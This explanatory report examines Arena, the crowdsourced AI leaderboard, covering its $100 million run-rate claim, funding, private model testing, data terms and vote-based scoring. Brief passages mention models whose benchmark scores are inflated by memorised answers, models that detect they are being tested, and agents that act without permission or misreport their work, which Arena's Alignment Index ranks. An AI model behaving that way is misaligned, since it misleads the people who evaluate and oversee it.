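# Arena's $100 Million in Annualized Revenue: How an AI Leaderboard Became a Paid Evaluation Business

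## What Arena is and what it announced in June 2026

Arena is an American company with a free website where anyone can send the same request to two AI models and vote for the better answer. It uses the votes to compile public leaderboards of models that write text and code, search the web, and make images and video. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. On 29 June 2026 the company announced that it had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, meaning that its recent revenue, scaled up to a full year, would exceed that amount.

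Arena's chief executive and co-founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced the revenue figure in *$100M in eight months*, a letter thanking the site's users. He wrote that Arena had reached $100 million in annualized revenue "within eight months of launching our enterprise offering". That offering, AI Evaluations, is a paid service that provides AI developers and other businesses with reports on how models perform with Arena's users. Arena's news page dates the launch to 16 September 2025, so the eight months ended in mid-May 2026, about six weeks before the letter. Angelopoulos told users that their votes helped sustain a free platform, and compared voting on models to taking part in a democracy. He also promoted Agent Mode, a month-old part of the site where models use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and invited customers, partners and investors to get in touch. The letter did not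 name any customers or disclose costs or profit.

The revenue came from AI Evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), which appeared the same day. The service had reached $30 million in annualized revenue by December, and its customers pay for what they use instead of a fixed subscription. Angelopoulos had told TechCrunch that many people did not know Arena made any money and still saw it as "an open-source project". Arena had sold nothing before the previous September.

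### Why AI developers want an outside test

Companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called model labs. A lab preparing a release has many versions of a model, and Arena's *FAQ* describes labs comparing them privately before choosing one. These comparisons show which version the lab's staff prefer and which scores best on its tests, but they are a poor guide to how well the public will like the model. Outsiders also have reason to discount the results, because the lab is grading a product it sells. Businesses that buy AI also have trouble judging models. In an article on Arena's January fundraising, The Next Web (2026) observed that suppliers' claims and standard test scores do not always hold up in daily use, and that a buyer's own testing is slow and expensive.

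The standard test of an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with an answer key. Developers give the model the questions and report the percentage it gets right, as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) explains. If the questions and answers are public, they can end up in the text that labs use to train models, much of which comes from the web. A model can then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, a problem called data contamination.

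Suppose a model can solve 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, and its training text contained the answers to half of the other 400. If the model has memorized all of those answers, it scores 80 percent instead of 60, and readers can't tell from the score that this happened. A rival model of equal ability looks much worse if its training text didn't include the answers. Newer models are trained on more recent copies of the web, which are more likely to contain the answers, so a benchmark tends to become less useful as it ages.

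Benchmark scores can mislead even when the test questions have not leaked. Quinn's *In The Arena*, a profile of the founders for the investment firm Felicis, compares building models for benchmark scores to teaching to the test, where the model masters the tested subjects while its makers neglect what people will ask of it. In October 2026 Arena made a newer complaint in its funding announcement, quoted in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, that fixed benchmarks fail once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena and Felicis, which has invested in it, both gain when fixed tests fall out of favour, but the case against such tests does not depend on their word, because contamination follows from how labs collect training text.

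Arena's remedy is a constant supply of new questions. In June 2025 the company said in *Hello from LMArena* that around 70 percent of each month's prompts, the requests that users type, were fresh, and concluded that no model could plan for them. That conclusion goes too far, because about 30 percent of prompts are not fresh, and a lab that cannot know the next question can still learn what kind of answer voters like. In the same post, the company called it a good thing when labs use tests and data from the site to fit their models to people's preferences. As The Next Web noted in January, Arena measures which answer people prefer, not which answer is correct, and a voter may well prefer a fluent answer with a mistake in it.

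### What a user does in a battle

Arena calls each comparison a battle and describes the steps in *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The user enters a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The user can send follow-up prompts to the same pair before voting for one, declaring a tie, or rejecting both as not good enough. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it draws new models for the next reply, even within the same chat.

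The models stay anonymous because users may favour an answer if they know it comes from a famous lab. Arena says votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the rankings. The site also has two modes that do not affect the leaderboard. In Side by Side mode, users pick the two models themselves, and in Direct mode, they talk to a single model.

Arena does not pay its voters. They get free use of the newest models, sometimes before public release. In return, Arena collects their prompts and votes, and its *How It Works* says that the company shares some of their feedback with model developers. The company says it removes identifying details first. It also argues that unpaid votes are better because people cast them out of interest in their own questions. But not paying voters also means that Arena relies on whoever chooses to take part and cannot select voters to match the general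 public.

Some of the names that appear after a vote are code names for models that a lab has not yet released. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena as "summit" before its launch, SiliconANGLE reported. Google tested its image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as "Nano-Banana", and when Arena announced the model's identity on 27 August 2025, the headline put the nickname first and the official name in brackets. By April 2025, the site had already hosted more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside about 400 public models.

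A test of this kind shows a lab how many strangers react to a model while the lab can still change it or choose another version. If the lab then releases the model and it meets Arena's listing rules, its score goes onto the public leaderboard under its official name, and the lab can advertise that score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings in launch announcements, according to The Next Web. A version that the lab decides not to release gets no public score.

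### From student project to company

The site began as a by-product of a chatbot called Vicuna. Wei-Lin Chiang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and fellow students spent about four months building Vicuna after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They took Meta's LLaMA model and trained it further on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. A group at Stanford had built a similar chatbot, and the Berkeley students wanted to prove that theirs was better. Quinn recounts that they first had ChatGPT judge the answers, found this method insufficiently rigorous, and then set up a site where people could judge them. The site drew 30,000 votes in a month, far more than the students had expected.

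Ion Stoica, Chiang's doctoral adviser and a co-founder of the data company Databricks, guided the work. Angelopoulos joined later from a different field, having written his doctorate on statistical methods for making machine learning more reliable. He expected the project to end in a paper, which came out in March 2024. Most of the students went back to their own research, but around the same time OpenAI brought the team an unreleased GPT-4 model to test with its identity hidden. Angelopoulos recalls that traffic to the site rose about tenfold when OpenAI launched the model, and that many of the new visitors stayed.

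Until then the site had belonged to LMSYS, a research collective with several other projects. In September 2024 it moved to its own web address. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) attributes the move to a wish for more independence and long-term growth. The founders incorporated in April 2025 as Arena Intelligence Inc., with Angelopoulos as chief executive, Chiang as chief technology officer and Stoica as chairman. Angelopoulos has said that without a company they could not have raised the money or hired the people to keep the site going.

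They did this before deciding what to sell. The company's announcement that April, *LMArena is Growing to Support our Community Platform*, said the business model was not "fully worked out", but named neutral evaluation for AI companies and firms that depend on AI as a likely product. Five months later the founders launched AI Evaluations for enterprises, model labs and developers. In January 2026 they shortened the company's name to Arena. The company said it had "outgrown the 'LM'", short for language model, as its rankings by then also covered images and video.

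Investors put in money both before and after there was a product, in three rounds.

| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Seed | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), UC Investments |
| January 2026 | Series A | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | Series B | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures |

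The first valuation has the weakest support. Arena itself announced the seed round's amount and investors, but the $600 million valuation comes from unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report, which PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* relayed. The January valuation has a firmer source. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised the company, puts it at $1.7 billion, including the new money. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports the terms of the October round, which coincided with the release of the Alignment Index, Arena's ranking of AI agents by how often they act without permission or misreport what they did.

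The project began at the University of California, whose investment arm, UC Investments, helped lead the first two rounds. Between January and October, Arena's valuation rose by about 80 percent while its annualized revenue more than tripled. Investors valued the company at roughly 57 times its annualized revenue of $30 million in January, and at no more than 31 times annualized revenue in October.

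### How many people use the site

In his June letter, Angelopoulos reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors on the platform. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Part of the gap comes from Direct mode, which has no voting. Arena also tells users in battles that they do not have to vote if they cannot decide.

These totals are consistent with earlier ones. McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* that the site had one million visitors a month when the founders incorporated in April 2025. When the paid service launched that September, TestingCatalog reported more than 3 million monthly users and 250 million conversations. By January 2026, Arena claimed over 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. Growing from 250 million conversations in September to 700 million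 in June requires a little under 50 million a month, which is close to that pace. The vote counts are also consistent. The site collected about 3 million votes in its first two years, Arena counted 50 million between the seed round and January, and the total reached 82 million by June.

Published counts of Arena's users and votes disagree. The Next Web wrote in June that users had submitted more than 10 million evaluations, while Arena reported 10 million people and 80 million votes. The Next Web most likely mistook the number of visitors for the number of comparisons. Five weeks later, 20VC's *Arena CEO* (2026), the web page for a podcast interview with Angelopoulos, gave "more than 30 million monthly users". In October, IT之家 reported Arena's claim of tens of millions of visitors a month, which is more consistent with 30 million than with 10 million.

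The site's monthly audience had taken about five months to double before June, so a tripling in five weeks would be a sharp break. The site may have grown that fast over the summer, but a change in what Arena counts is at least as likely. Arena describes the 10 million loosely, as "visitors" in Angelopoulos's letter and as "users" in the summary of it on the company's news page. The number of votes matters more for the rankings, since a visitor who never votes in a battle doesn't affect them.

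## What the $100 million figure measures

Annualized revenue, the measure behind Arena's $100 million, is also called a run rate. The usual formula is:

run rate = revenue in the latest month × 12

By this formula, Arena reached $100 million in annualized revenue once it earned about $8.3 million in a month. The $30 million it reported for December 2025 equals $2.5 million a month. Neither annualized figure is the amount customers paid over a year. When Angelopoulos wrote his letter, Arena had been selling AI Evaluations for nine and a half months and had probably earned less than $50 million from it.

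### Recurring revenue, booked revenue and profit

News reports often call such figures ARR. The term originally stood for annual recurring revenue, which The Information, a technology news site, defines as the subscription revenue a company expects over the next 12 months, based on its current monthly subscriptions. A company with 1,000 customers who each pay $1,000 a month has an ARR of $12 million. It can count on most of that money because subscribers keep paying until they cancel.

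N47's *Revenue models, metrics, and the investor conversation in the consumption era*, an essay from an investment firm, notes that many companies that charge by use have quietly redefined ARR as "annual run rate". OnlyCFO's *The "ARR" Guide for an AI World*, from a newsletter on company finance, points out that formal accounting standards govern revenue but not ARR, and says deception is widespread in the ARR figures that companies report.

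The Next Web reported that Arena described its $100 million as ARR, but the company has been more careful in writing. When it announced its January fundraising, Arena, then called LMArena, reported an "annualized consumption run rate" above $30 million (LMArena, 2026). In June, Angelopoulos wrote of an "annualized revenue run rate". Neither term means that the revenue will recur. The change in wording probably makes no difference, since a company that charges by use normally earns revenue as customers consume the service. But Arena has not explained either term, and any growth rate calculated from the two figures assumes that they measure the same thing.

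Booked revenue is what a company has earned and recorded in its accounts over a stated period. For a fast-growing company, it can be far below the run rate. Anthropic, for example, reported a run rate of more than $65 billion in July 2026, or about $5.4 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Its revenue for the second quarter was a little over $11.5 billion, an average of $3.8 billion a month. Both figures can be right because the run rate reflects the latest and highest sales, while the quarterly total includes the lower sales of April and May.

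A run rate also leaves out costs. Arena has to pay for the computing that runs the models, and The Information reported in January that some of the new funding would go towards that expense. Arena could have $100 million in annualized revenue and still lose money on each test it sells, and it has not said whether it is profitable.

### What happens when customers pay by use

Arena's customers pay for what they use, Angelopoulos told TechCrunch, so their bills rise and fall with the amount of testing they do. A software subscriber pays the agreed price even in months of little use, and The Next Web concluded that Arena's revenue does not recur in the same way. Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, says the charges depend on the number of battles, votes and prompts in a customer's tests. It calls the purchases episodic, with labs buying evaluations around model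 releases.

This pattern can distort a run rate calculated from one month's revenue. Suppose Arena normally earns $6.3 million a month, and a lab spends an extra $2 million in June to choose between versions of a new model. June's revenue is then $8.3 million, and the run rate is about $100 million. In July, after the model is released, the run rate falls to about $76 million, even though Arena has lost no customers.

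*Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent*, an essay from Intel's investment arm, Intel Capital, proposes calling this sort of income "experimental run-rate revenue." It describes customers who use an AI service more during development, then cut or end their spending when the experiment is over. The essay is mainly about businesses trying out AI, many of which may never need the service again. Model labs are steadier customers because they usually start work on another model soon after releasing one. Arena also has several labs as customers, and their busy periods need not coincide. Its revenue may therefore return regularly even without a contract that guarantees it.

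Usage-based pricing also helps a supplier when demand is rising, because a lab that wants twice as many tests can order them without negotiating a larger subscription. This may be one reason Arena's revenue more than tripled so quickly. With this pricing, revenue can also drop just as fast if labs release fewer models, cut their budgets or do more of the testing themselves.

Some companies limit this risk with contracts that, as N47 describes them, combine a fixed, recurring platform fee with a non-recurring charge for use. Customers may also commit to a minimum spend in return for a discount. Arena has not said whether its contracts include either feature. When LMArena launched the service, it promised customers set delivery times for their results, but that promise does not oblige them to buy another test.

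Angelopoulos wrote that the milestone showed Arena had built "a durable business". A run rate is weak evidence for that, because it reflects a single short period. Investors who want to know whether revenue will last usually compare what the same customers spend from one year to the next. Nobody could make that comparison for Arena in June 2026, because the service was less than a year old.

### Growth between December and June

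Arena has published a run rate for December and another for June, and nothing for the months between. If revenue grew by the same percentage every month, the rate was about 22 percent:

(100 ÷ 30)^(1/6) ≈ 1.22

The table uses that assumption to fill in the missing months. Those values are illustrative, as Arena itself reported only that it had "surpassed $30 million" and "crossed $100M".

| Month | Revenue in the month | Run rate |
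|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $2.5 million | $30 million |
| January 2026 | $3.1 million | $37 million |
| February 2026 | $3.7 million | $45 million |
| March 2026 | $4.6 million | $55 million |
| April 2026 | $5.6 million | $67 million |
| May 2026 | $6.8 million | $82 million |
| June 2026 | $8.3 million | $100 million |

The seven months add up to about $35 million. If monthly revenue stayed at $2.5 million through May and the whole increase came in June, the total would be $23 million. If the whole increase came in January, it would be about $52 million. The steady path is a reasonable guess between those extremes, but a business that depends on when a few large labs release models probably didn't grow that smoothly.

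AI Evaluations had been on sale for two and a half months before December. Even if it had earned as much in each of those months as it did in December, which is unlikely for a new product, they would add only about $6 million and bring the total since launch to roughly $41 million.

On the steady path, Arena earned about $32 million in the first half of 2026. If its monthly revenue then stayed at June's level through December, it would earn another $50 million, for a 2026 total of $82 million. To reach $100 million for the calendar year, it would need to average about $11.3 million a month in the second half. The summary at the top of Sacra's company profile lists "$100.00M" as Arena's revenue for 2026, but according to the text below it, this is an annualized figure for June, not a total for the year.

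The result also depends on which period a company annualizes. Commenting on Anthropic's figures in May, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that a run rate is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Two days later, he quoted a Reuters Breakingviews report on Anthropic's method, based on an unnamed source. According to the report, Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies that figure by 13, and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. Some companies annualize a whole quarter, according to N47.

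Arena is growing fast enough that the choice of period changes the annualized figure. On the steady path in the table, multiplying June's revenue by 12 gives $100 million. Multiplying the combined revenue of April, May and June by four gives $83 million, and multiplying the last week of June by 52 gives about $108 million. Arena has not said which period it used.

The consultancy L.E.K. lists a more cautious measure, usage-based ARR, which annualizes the trend in customers' use after adjusting for seasonal swings and the initial build-up. Such an adjustment would reduce the effect of a single large test before a launch, but Arena has not said whether it makes one.

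### The missing six weeks

The eight-month period in Angelopoulos's letter ended in mid-May, about six weeks before Arena announced the milestone. The Next Web and Sacra repeated the eight-month figure, but Sacra also dated the milestone to June, which is more than eight months after a September launch.

The simplest explanation is that Arena reached the $100 million rate in May and announced it later. A company that annualizes full calendar months can't calculate May's figure until the month ends and it has counted the sales. May is also the eighth full month after September. Another possibility is that Arena counted from a later date, such as the start of its first paid contract, although Angelopoulos wrote of "launching" the service.

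If the $100 million figure is based on May's revenue, growth was faster than the table suggests. Going from $30 million to $100 million in five months requires growth of about 27 percent a month. Total revenue from December to May would then be about $30 million. At the same pace, June's revenue would have annualized to about $127 million, well above the figure in the letter. That would still fit the letter's wording, since "crossed" sets no upper limit. June may also have been no better than May.

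The six-week difference hardly changes the size of the business, but it affects claims about how fast Arena grew. Angelopoulos called Arena "one of the fastest-growing companies of all time", a description that depends on how many months a company takes to reach a given run rate. Such rankings are unreliable when companies annualize different periods and start counting from different events.

### Felicis's $25 million

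Felicis, which co-led the January round, published another figure before the end of 2025. In *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models*, Senkut, Deng and colleagues wrote that Arena was "on track to exceed $25M in revenue by year-end". Read literally, this means Arena would book more than $25 million in 2025.

Revenue of $25 million in 2025 does not fit the run rate Arena reported. The service was on sale for only three and a half months that year. Even if every month had matched December's $2.5 million, revenue would have been less than $9 million. If sales had climbed steadily from zero to December's level, it would have been closer to $4 million. To reach $25 million, Arena would have needed to earn about $7 million a month from launch, almost three times what it earned in December.

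Earlier sales are unlikely to explain the gap, because they would have had to total at least $16 million before September, when Arena launched its first commercial product.

Senkut and colleagues almost certainly meant annualized revenue. A run rate of $25 million is about $2.1 million a month, a plausible forecast for a company that later reported a little over $2.5 million for December. They may instead have meant the value of signed contracts. The Information describes startups that quote investors the revenue they could earn from such contracts once they deliver the service. But a contract total would be close to Arena's own $30 million only by coincidence.

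In January, LMArena's post for users mentioned only "strong revenue growth", while its press release gave the $30 million figure. SiliconANGLE's report kept the full phrase "annualized consumption run rate", but later accounts often shortened it. By October, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* was citing TechCrunch to say that Arena's annualized revenue had been $30 million in January.

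### What investors paid for each dollar of run rate

Investors often compare young companies by dividing valuation by annualized revenue. Arena's multiple in January was 57, which means investors were paying for growth that had not yet happened. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* gives much lower multiples for two companies that sell human feedback to labs, about 20 for Mercor and about 19 for Scale AI.

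Much of that growth came within months. By June, the January valuation was only 17 times the new run rate. The October valuation of $3.1 billion was at most 31 times annualized revenue, because Arena said only that this revenue had exceeded $100 million. If revenue had kept growing by 22 percent a month after June, the September run rate would have been about $183 million and the multiple about 17.

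Arena has published nothing that confirms growth of that kind. In October it repeated the threshold it had announced more than three months earlier. If its revenue had nearly doubled in that time, Arena would have had good reason to say so while announcing a funding round, so the repeated figure is weak evidence that growth had slowed. But Arena may just as well have shown the new number only to investors, as companies often do.

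A growing company also looks cheaper when valued against its run rate than against its booked revenue. If Arena's monthly revenue followed the table until June and then stayed level, the company booked between $60 million and $65 million in the 12 months to September. October's valuation would be about 50 times that revenue. An investor who expects sales to keep rising will prefer the lower multiple based on the run rate, but revenue could fall below June's level if labs cut back on testing.

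### What Arena has not disclosed

As of early December 2026, Arena's latest public statement about its revenue was still that it "exceeded $100 million." Arena has not published a revenue total for any quarter or year.

Arena has also not said how many customers it has or how much the largest one pays. In January, The Information named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers. Sacra infers from the speed of growth that a small number of labs and large enterprises supplied most of the early revenue, which is plausible because few companies train leading models. The largest customer's share matters when customers pay by use. If one lab supplied 40 percent of June's revenue and stopped testing on Arena, the run rate would fall from $100 million to $60 million, compared with $95 million if it supplied 5 percent.

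Arena also has not published its margins, the share of revenue left after costs. Sacra expects Arena's costs to be higher than an ordinary software company's, partly because it pays other companies for access to their models. With a run rate of $100 million, Arena would have $70 million a year left for salaries and everything else if serving customers' tests cost 30 cents per dollar of revenue, but only $10 million if it cost 90 cents.

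Arena has not published an audit of its revenue, and as a private company it does not have to publish accounts. The outlets that reported the $100 million all relied on what Arena had said, so their number adds little to the figure's reliability. Sacra presents its figures as estimates, but they match Arena's announcements of $30 million and $100 million exactly and are not an independent check. The investors in the October round had the chance to examine the company's books before putting in $200 million. Their decision to invest makes an invented figure unlikely, but it does not show outsiders which period Arena annualized or how much of the revenue came from tests that customers may not repeat.

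## What customers pay for

Customers of AI Evaluations buy a private report on how Arena's users responded to their models. When LMArena launched the service in September 2025, it promised "comprehensive, in-depth evaluations" based on users' feedback, along with representative samples of that feedback and a service-level agreement committing the company to a delivery date for the results. It did not name prices, but it offered flexible terms to nonprofits and to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

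Arena's public documents explain how it tests an unreleased model, what data the lab receives and what users agree to, but not how it calculates a bill. Sacra's account of the charges is an outside estimate.

### How a private test runs

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy Arena last updated on 30 April, describes how labs can test unreleased models. A lab gives Arena access to a model, and Arena adds it to its battles under an anonymous label. The test continues until the model's score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, or until the lab withdraws the model. Arena then sends the results to the lab privately and takes the model off the site. A lab can test several versions before a release, each under its own label, if Arena has the capacity.

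Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, so two unreleased versions never face each other. A lab has to compare them by how well each does against public models. Arena also reserves at least 20 percent of battles for pairs of public models, so unreleased models could appear in as many as 80 percent, though the policy does not give their actual share.

The report gives a lab more than an overall score. In its January press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation* (2026), the company said it measured performance in fields such as software engineering, law, medicine and scientific research. It did not say how finely it divides those fields or how many votes each result is based on. The number of votes matters because a test with 1,000 votes may include only a few dozen about medicine.

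SiliconANGLE reported that customers can use the samples of feedback to verify the results. They can also read the conversations in which their model lost. In March 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, limited these samples to 20 percent of the votes. Arena's current policy has no such limit, and Arena says it shares conversation data to help labs improve their models. This sharing is central to a dispute over the rankings.

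The delivery date may be worth as much to a lab as the analysis. A lab with a launch date can't rely on a test that may finish too late to affect which model it releases. In June 2025, before the paid service existed, LMArena said it was doing its best, "given our capacity", to honour every request for an evaluation. Arena has not published its delivery times or what it owes customers if it misses them.

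The policy describes private tests only in terms of battles and votes. Since June 2026 Arena has also gathered data in Agent Mode, which Angelopoulos says lets it measure whether models complete long tasks and how often they make things up. Labs have good reason to want those measurements before a release, but the policy doesn't set out steps for testing agents privately.

Arena also sells to businesses that use AI without training it, but little is known about what they buy. The four customers that The Information named in January all develop models. An insurance company might want to know which model its customers would prefer to talk to, but votes from Arena's users would show this only if those users resembled the insurer's customers and asked similar things.

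### The comparison with software testing

On a podcast from a16z, one of the company's investors, Angelopoulos and his co-founders compared Arena's role to a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline in software development. When a programmer submits a change, the pipeline automatically rebuilds the program and runs tests on it. The programmer has to fix any change that fails a test. Once all the tests pass, the new version can go to users, sometimes within minutes.

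For a model lab, the change is a new version of the model, and Arena's users test it. The lab compares the results with those of the previous version, then releases the new one or trains it further. A lab that worked this way would buy tests throughout development instead of only before a launch, which would make Arena's revenue steadier. Arena would like to have this kind of business, but it has not published how often its customers test, so it may or may not have it already.

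The comparison with software testing is also inexact. An ordinary software test takes seconds and normally gives the same answer each time, while a test on Arena takes days and produces an estimate that becomes more precise as votes arrive.

AutoEval, which Arena introduced on 30 July 2026, removes much of the delay. Arena trained a model on millions of votes to predict which of two answers people will prefer. To test a new model, AutoEval has it answer prompts from real battles, then predicts whether users would have preferred its answers to the ones already collected. It produces a ranking in under an hour.

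Arena tested AutoEval on more than 40 models released after its training data ended. When two models were more than 10 points apart on Arena's scale, AutoEval picked the better one over 90 percent of the time, and every time when the gap exceeded 15 points. Arena suggests using it to shortlist versions before a full test with human voters. The company has not said whether customers pay for AutoEval. If customers use it widely, they may need fewer human votes per version, but they may also test more versions.

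### A hypothetical choice between three versions

Suppose a lab has trained three versions of a model, A, B and C, and will release one. The figures in this example are invented. Each version battles the same mix of public models. After 1,000 votes on each version, A has won 54 percent of its battles, B 52 percent and C 49 percent, excluding ties.

With so few votes, luck can easily produce a gap of 4 percentage points between two equally good versions. A is probably better than C, but the lab can't tell whether it is better than B. The lab needs about 4,800 votes for each version to judge a gap of 2 points with the usual 95 percent confidence, so it continues to 5,000. If Arena charges by the vote, as Sacra believes, the test costs five times the minimum because two of the versions were so close.

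Assume that the overall percentages stay the same, and that a quarter of the votes concern coding. Arena's report might then contain these win rates:

| Version | All prompts | Coding | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| B | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| C | 49% | 58% | 46% |

A lab with a general chatbot would probably release A. A lab that earns most of its money from programmers would consider C more seriously, because it beat A by 10 points in coding despite coming last overall. Each version has 1,250 coding votes, so a gap that large is unlikely to be luck.

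The lab's staff could then read a sample of the coding battles that A lost to learn what to fix, which they couldn't learn from the win rates alone. They might find that A explained its programs at length but left parts of them unfinished. They could try to correct this in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers adjust a model using feedback, before sending Arena a fourth version.

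### Where free evaluation begins

Arena says it evaluates a model free of charge once the developer has staged it for public release. When LMArena launched the paid service, it also promised to keep the leaderboard free to read and to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest".

A model normally qualifies for the leaderboard if people can download it, reach it through a public API, or use it in a widely available service such as ChatGPT. Arena also accepts some models shortly before release, which is probably what it means by "staged". The lab must announce publicly that the model will be available within two weeks of its score appearing, and confirm in writing that the version on Arena is the one it will release. Until then, Arena's users must be able to talk to the model directly. If the lab misses the deadline or releases a different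 version, Arena removes the score until it can test the public one.

A lab can end a private test at any point, but it has much less control over a public one. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or end the test, and it publishes the result whatever it is. The lab must then keep the model available for at least 30 days.

Private testing can also get a model a public score sooner. If Arena collected votes on the model before its release, it can publish a score based on those votes, marked as preliminary until enough new ones arrive. The lab may therefore have a score to advertise on launch day, when it might otherwise have to wait for votes or rely on AutoEval.

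Labs ran hundreds of pre-release tests before Arena sold anything, so some of what they now buy is a service they used to get for free, with a promised delivery date and perhaps a fuller analysis added. It is unclear whether a lab can still run a private test without paying, because the policy doesn't list any fees.

### What users give in return

Arena gives its users free access to models and sells what it learns from their prompts and votes. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users own what they type and what the models produce for them, but they give Arena a permanent and irrevocable licence to use it. The licence lets Arena "derive revenue or other remuneration" from the material and pass these rights on to others. Users may not accept payment for votes, a rule that protects the rankings from manipulation. Arena also keeps the right to start charging for the site.

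Labs receive what users write in two ways. Arena passes each prompt to the companies that run the models, and it warns that they may not have to keep it confidential. Labs can also receive conversation data later as part of an evaluation. This data is more valuable to them because it can show which answer the user preferred.

Arena's privacy policy allows it to share more personal information than its FAQ describes. In the FAQ, Arena says it removes identifying details from any data it gives to the public or to a lab that is improving its models. In its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Arena reserves the right to give AI developers users' content "and other personal information" for use in "evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". It adds that it does not necessarily control what they do with the information. Arena may still follow the stricter practice in its FAQ every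 time.

Arena uses automatic tools to find and remove personal details. These tools can recognize a phone number much more easily than a description of a small company's legal troubles, which might identify the user just as well. The privacy policy advises users not to submit anything they would not want made public, because Arena may publish prompts and answers.

Arena also says that it does not "sell" personal information as state privacy laws define the word. It can still earn money from users' conversations, because its customers pay for evaluations and its privacy policy treats a person's use of a model as an instruction to share data with the model's developer.

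The data could become more sensitive as people use Arena for work. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, users have been able to connect Gmail, Google Drive and other services to Agent Mode since 27 October 2026. The February terms treat material from linked accounts as the user's own content, so a literal reading puts it under the same licence. Arena's rights may be narrower than that, because it says it follows Google's limits on the use of data from Google accounts, and it can attach separate terms to individual features.

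### What the free site costs to run

Arena's largest expense is probably the computing needed to generate the models' answers, though it has published no figures. With a little under 50 million conversations a month and annualized revenue of $100 million, it takes in about 17 cents per conversation. If the answers in an average conversation cost Arena 5 cents, they would consume about 30 percent of its revenue. At 15 cents, they would consume about 90 percent, leaving about 10 percent for salaries and other expenses.

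The true average depends on what people ask for. A short text answer from a small model costs very little, while a video or a long answer from one of the most capable models costs far more. Each battle also needs two answers, so when Arena tests a customer's unreleased model, it also needs an answer from a public model, often one sold by a rival of the customer. Labs may let Arena use their unreleased models for free, which would reduce the bill, but the policy does not specify who pays.

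Agent Mode is likely to raise Arena's costs, because an agent may call a model many times to complete one request. In June, Angelopoulos reported that Agent Mode had more than 5 million turns a month and that use was growing by 10 percent a week, a rate that would double it in a little over seven weeks. Arena's revenue grows only if labs buy more evaluations, so a surge in free use could raise costs long before it raises revenue.

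### Max and other products

Arena also uses its votes to build its own products. The best known is Max, a router launched in February 2026 that picks a model for each prompt based on what each model does well. Arena trained Max on more than 5 million votes and tested it in battles under code names, much as labs do with their models. One version reached first place on Arena's overall leaderboard with a score of 1,500. Another scored 1,495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model.

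At first Max handled only text and worked only in Direct mode, according to a help page from Arena (2026). In May the company extended it to web search, images and the visible parts of websites. In Arena's tests with prompts that included pictures, Max sent 62 percent to a single OpenAI model, but sending the rest to other models raised its score by 12 points.

There is no published revenue figure for Max or for the other features Arena added in 2026, such as tools for building complete web applications and a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. Arena announced no price for Max, and The Next Web attributed the $100 million to AI Evaluations. The new features may still help sales indirectly by attracting users whose work resembles what labs want to test.

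Sacra's *Arena becomes model routing infrastructure* proposes a way to charge for Max. Developers would send their applications' requests to Arena, which would forward each one to a suitable model and return the answer. OpenRouter already makes money by routing requests this way. Developers would pay Arena for as long as people used their applications, so its income would depend less on when labs release new models. Arena would also learn which models work well in finished products. But it would then be ranking labs and selling them evaluations while also choosing which of their models receive paying traffic.

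## How votes become a ranking

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. Every AI model receives one number, its Arena score, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half of their battles. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores, so a model at 1,500 has the same chance against one at 1,400 as a model at 1,200 has against one at 1,100. The table applies the formula to four score differences.

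| Lead | Battles the leader should win | Direct battles needed to tell the lead from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | 50 |
| 50 points | 57% | 190 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 18,600 |

The last column uses the 95 percent level. A model with a 10-point lead should win 51.44 percent of its battles, 1.44 percentage points more than an even split. In n battles between equal models, chance moves the result by up to 1.96 × 0.5/√n in 95 percent of cases, and that margin shrinks to 1.44 percentage points when n is about 4,600. With that many battles, a model with a true 10-point lead would still pass the test only about half the time, because chance can also lower its win rate. Arena would need about 9,500 battles to detect the lead four times out of five.

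Few pairs of models meet that often. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, so a million battles spread evenly would give each pair about 200. Most of the evidence for ranking two neighbours therefore comes from their battles against other models, and it takes more votes to detect the same difference indirectly. If two models never meet but both face the same opponent of similar strength, each needs about 9,300 battles against that opponent before a 10-point difference becomes clear.

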